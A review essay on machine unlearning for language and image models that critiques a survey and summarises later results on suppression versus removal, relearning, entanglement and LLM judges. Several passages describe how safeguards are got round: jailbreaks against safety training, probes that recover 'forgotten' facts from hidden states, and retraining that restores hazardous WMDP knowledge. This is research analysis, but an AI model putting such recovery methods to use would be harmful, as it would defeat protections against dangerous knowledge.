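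The weakest step is the idea that bad examples are enough. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning for language models, points out that gradient ascent trains a model on what to avoid but not on what to say instead. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe a "squeezing effect" in NPO, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, in which the probability shifts to paraphrases of the forgotten text. Suppose the bank's model answers a question about the customer's income with "$84,000" 60% of the time, "eighty-four thousand dollars" 30% of the time and "I can't share that" 10% of the time. If training removes only the first answer and the other two keep their proportions, the second rises to 75%.

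The scoring in the SKU paper hides this problem. GPT-4 judged the answers and was instructed to count as harmless any refusal, blank answer, random text without offensive words, or irrelevant remark such as "Sky is blue". A low harm rate therefore doesn't show that the model responds sensibly. Someone who asks about an overdose needs to hear about emergency help, but a blank answer would count as harmless.

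Eraser, another method in the survey, adds the missing instruction by training the model to copy the original model's refusals. But the original model learned those refusals from alignment training, so Eraser adds to that training and does not replace it.

It is hard to justify calling unlearning an "effective alternative" to RLHF, because neither the SKU paper nor the survey tests it against a model trained with RLHF. The closest comparison is fine-tuning on safe answers, which lowered the harm rate from 54% to 18.5% in a smaller model, OPT-2.7B, but only from 57% to 52% in LLaMA2-7B. Good examples alone were not enough, which gives some support to Liu and colleagues' view that bad examples are useful.

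### The survey's one comparison

The survey's only direct comparison is a chart of four methods on LLaMA2-7B: gradient ascent, gradient ascent with "mismatch" (which also trains on random ordinary responses), a plain task vector, and SKU. The SKU paper gives figures for the same methods and model, but it does not use MMLU to measure general ability.

| Method | Harmful answers, prompts used in unlearning | Harmful answers, new prompts | Perplexity on normal prompts | Similarity to original answers |
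|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57% | 55% | 19.84 | 0.850 |
| Gradient ascent | 2% | 1% | over 1,000 | −2.115 |
| Gradient ascent with mismatch | 3.5% | 5% | over 1,000 | −1.995 |
| Task vector | 35% | 39% | 72.22 | −1.341 |
| SKU | 3% | 3.5% | 24.86 | −1.211 |

Perplexity measures how poorly another language model, here GPT-2, predicts the text. A value of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely words at each step, while a value over 1,000 usually means gibberish. Both forms of gradient ascent stopped harmful answers by wrecking the model. SKU improved on them by stopping nearly as many while leaving the model able to write fluently.

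The last column of the table, rather than fluency, comes closest to measuring locality, or whether the answers stayed the same. SKU scored −1.211 there and the original model scored 0.850, so SKU's answers to normal prompts seem to have changed a great deal. Each harm rate also rests on 100 prompts, too few to separate 2% from 3%. The tests used only direct requests, and the team said it did not know how SKU would stand up to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards.

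### Removed or only hidden?

Liu and colleagues also call for "robust unlearning" in the survey. They cite a jailbreak study that got past the safety training of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini with success rates close to 100%, and they hope unlearning can become a defence. For that to work, unlearned models would have to resist attack better than models with ordinary safety training. Shankar and colleagues report that Jakub Łucki and colleagues found no meaningful difference. With full access to an unlearned model, Łucki's team raised its score on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, without changing its weights.

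A newer paper, *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), suggests why. A model's final step, the decoder, turns the last layer's activations, or hidden state, into a score for every possible next word. The researchers trained a new decoder, or probe, for each layer on 80% of the questions and answers that a model was supposed to have forgotten, then tested the probe on the other 20%.

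One question asked what year a party in a news story took place, and the correct answer was 2005. A LLaMA2-7B model that had unlearned the story with NPO answered 2004, but the probe at layer 28 recovered 2005. The same happened with two other unlearning methods. The team found similar leaks in LLaMA-3.2-1B on TOFU's fictional authors and in Zephyr-7B on WMDP's biology questions.

On WMDP, RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous subjects, lowered the multiple-choice score to 31.2%, not far above guessing, while NPO lowered it only to 42.5%. But probes that wrote free answers recovered more from RMU's hidden states than from NPO's. The multiple-choice score can miss such knowledge because a model can fail a question merely by ranking the four options wrongly.

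Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can keep a fact without showing it. Let $S$ be the fact, $R$ the hidden state, $Z$ the next word and $C$ the text so far. Suppose the model stores $S$ along a direction that raises every word's score by nearly the same amount. An equal rise changes nothing in the output: scores of 2 and 1 give two words probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 12 and 11. With $I$ for information, the theorem gives

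$$I(S;R) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 + \frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\right), \qquad I(S;Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

Here $\mu_S$ is the signal that encodes the fact, $N(\mu_S)$ measures its spread, $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise, and $\varepsilon$ measures how far the rise is from equal. If the signal's spread is three times the noise variance, the hidden state holds at least one bit about the fact (using base-2 logarithms). If $\varepsilon = 0$, the output reveals nothing about it. The theorem shows that the hidden state can hold information that the output doesn't reveal, but only the probes provide evidence on whether this happens.

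The probes are good but imperfect evidence. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, so a probe may learn something about an author from some questions and use it on the rest. Probing a model that had never seen the forget set would show how much of the score comes from this, but the team lists no such model.

Their proposed remedy, PARS, trains the model to make its hidden states useless to the probes, which helps somewhat. After further training on a small part of the forgotten news, the overlap between a model's text and the original articles, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 0.3 to 41.5 for NPO and from 0.9 to 26.8 for PARS. On TOFU, PARS did no better than NPO after further training. The paper's introduction describes PARS's forgetting on TOFU as "perfect", but its results table gives a leakage score of 13.0, against 26.7 for the original model.

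Recovering unlearned information doesn't always require access to a model's internals. According to Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), a model that passes standard tests of forgetting may still reveal the information when questioned differently.

### Accuracy regained after further training

Further training might simply teach a model the forgotten facts again. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a test that largely rules this out. They split the forget set into two parts that shared as little information as possible and made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn both. They then retrained it on the larger part and tested it on the smaller one. Any accuracy it regained there probably came from knowledge that unlearning had left behind.

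The table shows accuracy on the smaller part after unlearning and again after retraining. "Years" is a set of questions about the dates of twentieth-century events.

| Subject | Original model | RMU | MLP Breaking + CIR | MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% → 54.6% | 20.2% → 37.2% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| WMDP biology | 64.0% | 26.7% → 49.8% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
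| Years | 68.4% | 33.0% → 64.3% | 32.7% → 39.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

After RMU, retraining brought back about 90% of the lost accuracy in cybersecurity, 62% in biology and 88% on dates.

Xiao and colleagues trace this to the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few "dominant" directions account for most of the variation, and many "minor" ones account for the rest. Standard unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and retraining reverses those changes fastest. For a direction with variance $\sigma_k^2$, they estimate that $T$ steps of retraining undo a share

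$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

of the change, where $c$ is a constant. Suppose $cT = 1$. A direction with a variance of 3 recovers 95% of the way, and one with a variance of 0.03 recovers only 3%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore removes the dominant directions from the calculation before the model unlearns. It worked best when added to two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks away from their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from the training updates. Much of the improvement came from CIR. In cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining fell from 55.8% with MLP Breaking alone to 37.2% with CIR added and 31.6% with MCU as well. The full combination did little damage elsewhere, with MMLU scores between 63.8% and 64.7%, against 65.1% for the original model.

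This is the most encouraging result here, but it covers only one kind of attack. Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work and warn developers against treating unlearning as a complete guarantee. By their formula, a hundred times as much retraining would also recover 95% of the change in the minor direction above. They argue that real retraining would recover less, because its updates along minor directions tend to cancel out.

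### Where hiding is enough

Suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, as *SoK* acknowledges. The case for this is strongest when people can use a model only through its provider's service. They can prompt the model, but they can't attach a probe or retrain it. The provider can also screen requests, block users and fix weaknesses as they are found. It then matters much less what someone with the model's weights could extract.

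Shankar and colleagues accept part of this argument. They match each threat to the depth of unlearning it requires. For copyrighted text, they consider suppression sufficient, because the usual threat is a user who gets the model to reproduce a passage. For hazardous knowledge, they ask for "true forgetting", meaning equivalence to a model retrained without the data, which none of the methods they review reliably achieves. They set this higher standard because attackers range from ordinary users to people with full access. They say suppression stops casual users but not an attacker who searches systematically for a prompt that gets around it.

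Their requirement seems too strict for a hosted model. A provider that monitors its service and keeps the weights private doesn't need a model that would stay safe if outsiders had the weights. It still needs to test the whole service against determined users, and letting customers fine-tune the model removes some of its protection.

The argument fails once anyone can download the weights. A user can then run the model without the provider's filters, read its hidden states and retrain it, and the provider can't recall the copies. Xiao and colleagues cite work showing that even fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks can accidentally undo unlearning.

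### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data. The survey compares unlearning with RLHF and with model editing, which replaces one fact with another, but not with filtering. According to *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into models with downloadable weights, where suppression fails.

If a filter catches every relevant document before training, the model is trained without the forget set, which is the standard that classical unlearning tries to match afterwards. Further training can't restore knowledge the model never had, so an attacker has to find the hazardous material and teach it to the model from scratch.

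But the filter first has to detect that material. A narrow filter misses some documents, while a broad one removes biology or computer security material that students and defenders need. A capable model may also infer some of the missing information from harmless sources, or use a hazardous document that someone pastes into the prompt. Filtering doesn't help with already trained models unless developers retrain them. It also doesn't help the bank's customer if she asks for deletion after training, when the choice is between unlearning and full retraining.

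## Which other problems does it leave open, and where do they stand now?

Liu and colleagues end with four challenges and three future directions. The challenges are copyright, theoretical analysis, knowledge entanglement, and the trade-off between locality and generalizability. The future directions are keeping unlearning consistent as a model changes, making it robust to attack, and finding out whether language models can judge unlearning reliably. The relearning results of Xiao and colleagues show that much remains to be done on robustness. Progress on the other six problems has varied.

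### Copyright and deletion duties

Liu and colleagues argue that copyright is harder to handle in language models than in image generators, partly because the goal is unclear. The bank can identify the customer record it wants removed, but a novel also enters the training data through reviews, quotations and plot summaries. Removing everything connected with the book would therefore remove some ordinary knowledge too. It is also unclear whether an attacker could recover a protected work by targeting a similar one.

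The best-known early attempt came from Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, who tried in 2023 to make a model forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced expressions peculiar to the books with common ones, so that a sentence about Hogwarts might become one about an ordinary school, and fine-tuned the model on the result. Liu and colleagues warn that this can make a model less useful and more prone to hallucination, which is unsurprising, since the model is trained to produce plausible substitutes and not to decline to answer. Guangyao Dou and Zheyuan Liu, who both worked on the survey, also worked on a copyright method called SSU. The survey groups SSU with other methods that train models to give random or substitute responses, and makes the same criticism of them all.

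Better substitutes would still leave a deeper problem, which Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) illustrate with Spiderman in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. If a company retrains an image generator without any copyrighted pictures of him, the model may still draw something very like him, because generative models can produce things that were not in their training data. Removal works on individual items in a dataset, and the general idea of Spiderman is not one of them. Suppression, for example with an output filter, can block pictures of him but can't control what people do with the ones that get through. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full legal compliance, and suggest that policymakers consider what counts as reasonable best efforts.

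Suppression may still satisfy a publisher who objects only to a model printing whole chapters, but not one who objects to the company training on the book.

The law on personal data is less settled than many unlearning papers imply. Article 17 of the GDPR lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies erase their data. Researchers often take this to cover trained models as well as datasets, but Bogen and colleagues, several of whom work at law schools, call that reading "very much up for debate". They think it would be extreme to delete a whole model over one request, because thousands of other people's data also went into it. A company could batch requests and retrain periodically, but it might still have to retrain many times. They add that a deletion request may have nothing to do with the model's outputs.

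### Guarantees and differential privacy

Liu and colleagues wanted theoretical work to refine the aims of unlearning, perhaps through its links to differential privacy, and to prove that particular methods work. Their main example of such a proof was the theorem that NPO collapses more slowly than gradient ascent.

Differential privacy limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Its definition uses the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as the classical definition of unlearning, so a model trained this way comes with a deletion guarantee for any single record, as *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) points out. The developer doesn't have to change the model when a deletion request arrives. But the guarantee often lowers performance a lot, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), and it weakens as requests add up. With $\delta = 0$, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$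 for one record becomes $k\varepsilon$ for $k$ records. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a hundred deletions raise the bound to 10, which lets the probability of a given training result differ by a factor of about 22,000 depending on whether those records were included.

Work in 2026 makes use of the fact that unlearning starts with a known dataset and a known deletion request, whereas differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset and every record in it. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* shows that a developer with access to all the data can need less random noise for unlearning than for privacy. For example, removing one person from some datasets moves the median income a long way, and a privacy guarantee has to allow for those datasets. If the incomes in the actual dataset are close together around the middle, removing one barely moves the median, so a little noise is enough to hide the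 change. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) goes further and sets the noise according to the particular record being removed.

These certificates rest on strong assumptions. *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) notes that much of the earlier work requires a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl. If the bowl is steep enough, removing a record moves its lowest point by a limited amount, and noise can cover the shift. A neural network's loss has many low points, and removing one record might lead training to a different one.

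*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) avoids this problem by clipping and adding noise. In one version, the developer limits the size of the model's parameters, adds random noise, and then fine-tunes on the retained data with more clipping and noise. The first noisy step gives a weak guarantee, and each later one strengthens it. According to *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, the drawback is that several settings affect one another, and the developer has to retune them for each model and dataset.

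None of this yet provides what Liu and colleagues asked for. Bogen and colleagues say that nearly all methods with such proofs come from supervised learning and don't carry over directly to generative models. Many certificates also limit the distance between two models' parameters, which, as *Abstract Gradient Training* points out, does not directly guarantee anything about their predictions. Even a perfect certificate would guarantee only that the unlearned model resembles the retrained one, and the retrained model might still draw Spiderman.

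### Entanglement and the trade-off

The survey's third and fourth challenges are largely the same problem. In the third, pieces of knowledge overlap inside a model, so removing one damages another. In the fourth, methods that remove the targeted knowledge more thoroughly tend to preserve less of the rest. Overlap is a main cause of that trade-off, and the survey's title for the fourth challenge begins with "Knowledge Entanglement". Its examples would fit under either heading. In tests on TOFU's invented authors, models often forgot unrelated information too. When Gandikota and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style from an image generator, some versions of their method also changed the generator's imitations of other artists.

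Overlap can also let forgotten facts leak out. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested this with questions that need several steps of reasoning. If a model has forgotten that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, a tester can ask on which continent he held citizenship. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO cut accuracy by 71.9% for direct questions but only 26.8% for questions that work backwards from a false consequence. RMU, which scrambles a model's activations, was more effective on some indirect questions than on direct ones, cutting accuracy by 87.9% on questions that combine several conditions and 22.0% on direct questions. A developer could close these gaps by removing the connected facts too, but those may be facts the model should keep.

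For images, Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, measured leakage and damage together. They ran 13 methods on the generator Stable Diffusion v1.4, erasing five objects in separate runs: dog, bear, horse, cat and castle. They then made about 200 images from each of four kinds of prompt. One kind named the target, one only hinted at it (a jockey at a racetrack, for a horse), one named related concepts such as a donkey, and one named unrelated things. A classifier decided what each picture showed. These are averages for five of the methods:

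| Method | Target gone, direct prompts | Target appears, indirect prompts | Related concepts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 58.7% | 100% |
| UCE | 80.6% | 10.5% | 88.6% |
| SEOT | 82.6% | 24.5% | 85.1% |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5% | 9.0% | 71.5% |
| SLD | 99.6% | 0.5% | 58.8% |
| STEREO | 99.8% | 3.5% | 18.0% |

None of the 13 methods scored both above 90% in the first column and above 80% in the last. TRUST, which was designed to preserve other concepts, came closest, with 94.2% and 76.4%.

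Wang and colleagues also prove that some damage is unavoidable under their assumptions. Let $\kappa$ be the share of the target's region of activations that other concepts also occupy, and $\varepsilon$ the highest probability with which any prompt still produces the target. Let $\gamma$ be the average disturbance to the activations of other concepts, and $L$ a limit on how sharply the chance of drawing a concept can change as activations move. Then

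$$\gamma \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L}$$

They estimate $\kappa$ at 0.27 for castle and 0.89 for dog. For equally thorough erasure, the minimum disturbance is therefore 3.3 times as large for dog. Under STEREO, the measured disturbance to related concepts was 257.0 for dog and 75.9 for castle, a ratio of 3.4.

The proof assumes that erasing a concept must change the target's activations at the layer being studied. A filter that discards finished pictures of horses doesn't change any activations, so the theorem doesn't rule it out.

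The choice of related concepts is a bigger weakness. They include "puppy" and "labrador" for dog, and "mare" for horse. A model that has forgotten dogs should not draw a labrador, so some of what the test counts as damage looks like successful unlearning. This affects the most dramatic figure, STEREO's 1.8% for concepts related to dog. It matters less for castle, where the related concepts include palaces and fortresses and STEREO still kept only 32%. The team tested objects but not artistic styles, so this test doesn't cover the Van Gogh case.

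A correlation between overlap and damage doesn't show that one causes the other. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) came closer to testing causation by varying the overlap themselves. They trained six small language models on the same Wikipedia articles. In each layer they set aside a few parameters for biology, and for part of the training they let biology articles update only those. The longer they did this, the more separate biology became from other subjects inside the model.

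Wybitul and colleagues then made each model forget biology. With RMU and a form of gradient ascent, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model at the same level of forgetting. With a third method, the ordinary model lost only 1.3 times as much as they did, and the error ranges overlapped. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may also have changed other properties of the models. Like filtering the training data, the approach requires a developer to know in advance what the model may have to forget.

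Developers may be able to reduce the overlap afterwards. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a training term that pushes the model's representations of the forget set away from those of the retain set. In the best case, a measure of entanglement on news articles fell from 92.2 to 11.1. Applying the term on its own before unlearning also improved the result.

Removing many image concepts at once is also difficult because the changes for different targets conflict. Deng and colleagues score each channel in the cross-attention layers by how well its activity predicts that a target concept is in the prompt, then mainly change the high-scoring channels. They report removing up to five times as many concepts as the best earlier method while keeping image quality acceptable.

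### When the model changes again

Because companies keep updating their models, Liu and colleagues worry that later training will add new unwanted material to an unlearned model, or that fine-tuning on material similar to what was removed will reverse the unlearning. A company that receives deletion requests every week faces a version of this problem even if it adds no new data, because each deletion changes the model again and could undo earlier ones.

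Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, deleted up to 300 face photographs, one after another, from an image generator. They counted a photograph as forgotten if the model's attempt to reproduce it scored below 0.7 on a measure of similarity. They checked once straight after each deletion and again at the end. Nobody attacked the model or showed it the deleted photographs again, yet many came back:

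| Method | Average similarity straight after deletion (300 requests) | Returned after 50 requests | Returned after 300 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SISS | 0.29 | 2.0% | 7.9% |
| FU | 0.22 | 0.7% | 19.1% |
| ReTrack | 0.35 | 2.2% | 49.8% |
| Prompt-Free | 0.38 | 22.7% | 52.3% |
| EraseDiff | 0.19 | 12.3% | 53.9% |
| LASTING | 0.24 | 0% | 3.1% |

EraseDiff looked best immediately after each deletion but was worst at the end. ReTrack seemed nearly as stable as SISS after 50 requests, but by 300 about half of its forgotten photographs had returned. Testing only immediately after each deletion would have missed both problems.

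Kim and colleagues tested whether slightly altered versions of a deleted photograph could give early warning that it would return. Sometimes the model could still easily remove noise from a near copy after it had apparently forgotten the original. Their score is the fraction by which the model's error is lower on the easiest near copy than on the photograph itself, so errors of 0.04 and 0.10 give a score of 0.6. The score is a useful but far from certain predictor. Given one photograph that later returned and one that did not, it ranked them correctly 67% to 75% of the time, depending on the method.

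Their own method, LASTING, repeatedly finds the easiest near copy and unlearns that instead of the original. It still let about nine of the 300 photographs return.

Repeated deletion requests can also wreck a model without restoring the deleted knowledge. In *MLUBench*, Li, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text. They divided 127 real people, animals, films and other subjects into four rounds of deletion. With gradient ascent on LLaVA-7B, the forgetting score for the first round fell from 0.38 to 0.01 by the end of the fourth. The score rewards only good refusals, so a correct answer, an invented one and gibberish can all score zero, and the drop alone doesn't show that the knowledge returned.

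The other results suggest that the model was producing gibberish. Its score on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthful answers, fell from 0.437 after the first round to zero after the fourth. After one round, it already scored only 0.12 on subjects it should have remembered. Li and colleagues blame a breakdown in the link between vision and language. Updating only the language part or only the vision part also led to collapse, which is consistent with their explanation but also with ordinary damage to either part.

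The proposed remedy, LUMoE, leaves the original model unchanged. For each round of unlearning, it trains a separate adapter to refuse questions about the material to be forgotten. A second model identifies the subject of each question and switches on the matching adapter. Forgetting scores stayed at 0.95 or above through all four rounds. Part of LUMoE's lead over the other methods comes from scoring that favours refusals, which only LUMoE is trained to give. The unwanted knowledge stays in the original model, which answers whenever the second model fails to recognise the subject. As with in-context unlearning, the operator has to keep a record of what the system is supposed to forget.

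A second benchmark of repeated unlearning requests, *ICU-Bench* (2026), focuses on private documents. Neither benchmark resolves the other half of the problem raised in the survey, which is that a model can relearn unwanted material from new data.

### Language models as judges

Several of these scores come from another language model. Liu and colleagues doubt that such scores are reliable, because language models have biases and their scores may depend on the wording of the instructions. GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was used to evaluate the output of SKU, Eraser and other methods in the survey.

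Researchers have since compared judges with people, mostly with good results. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tests whether AI agents can delete things from their stored memory. A human annotator who had not seen the judge's verdicts agreed with them on 98 of 100 answers. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) compared the judge's scores with those of five experts, using 1,080 items, and found only small differences. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether a judge did at least about as well as a randomly chosen human annotator. On 120 questions, the judge met that standard against two of three graduate students, which was enough to pass the test.

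These tasks were fairly easy because the judge usually had the correct answer. Agreement was less complete on a harder task in *Do LLMs Really Forget? Evaluating Unlearning with Knowledge Correlation and Confidence Awareness* (2025), a different paper from the one by Reisizadeh and colleagues. There the judge had to decide whether someone could infer a forgotten fact from a network of related facts. Its scores correlated strongly with human scores overall, but it often gave higher scores than people did when the network held 50 to 100 facts. The researchers suggest that the people had missed some possible inferences, so the human scores may not have been correct.

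Comparing one judge with another is weaker evidence, since both may make the same mistake. In *REDaCT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o agreed on 94% of 100 responses. Li and colleagues tried three judges on MLUBench, and LUMoE came out far ahead of gradient ascent with all three. But the scores varied by judge. After the first round of gradient ascent, the score for knowledge the model should have kept was 0.12 with GPT-4o, 0.19 with Gemini and 0.36 with Claude.

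The survey's concern about instructions has received less attention. *REDaCT* reuses an earlier benchmark's judging prompt word for word. This makes results easier to compare but doesn't test whether different wording would change them. Human checks can miss the same problem. The annotator in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* worked from a grading rubric, so the 98% figure shows only that the judge applied the rules much as a person would. If the rules count a blank answer as harmless, as they did for SKU, even a careful annotator following them will make the same mistake as the judge.
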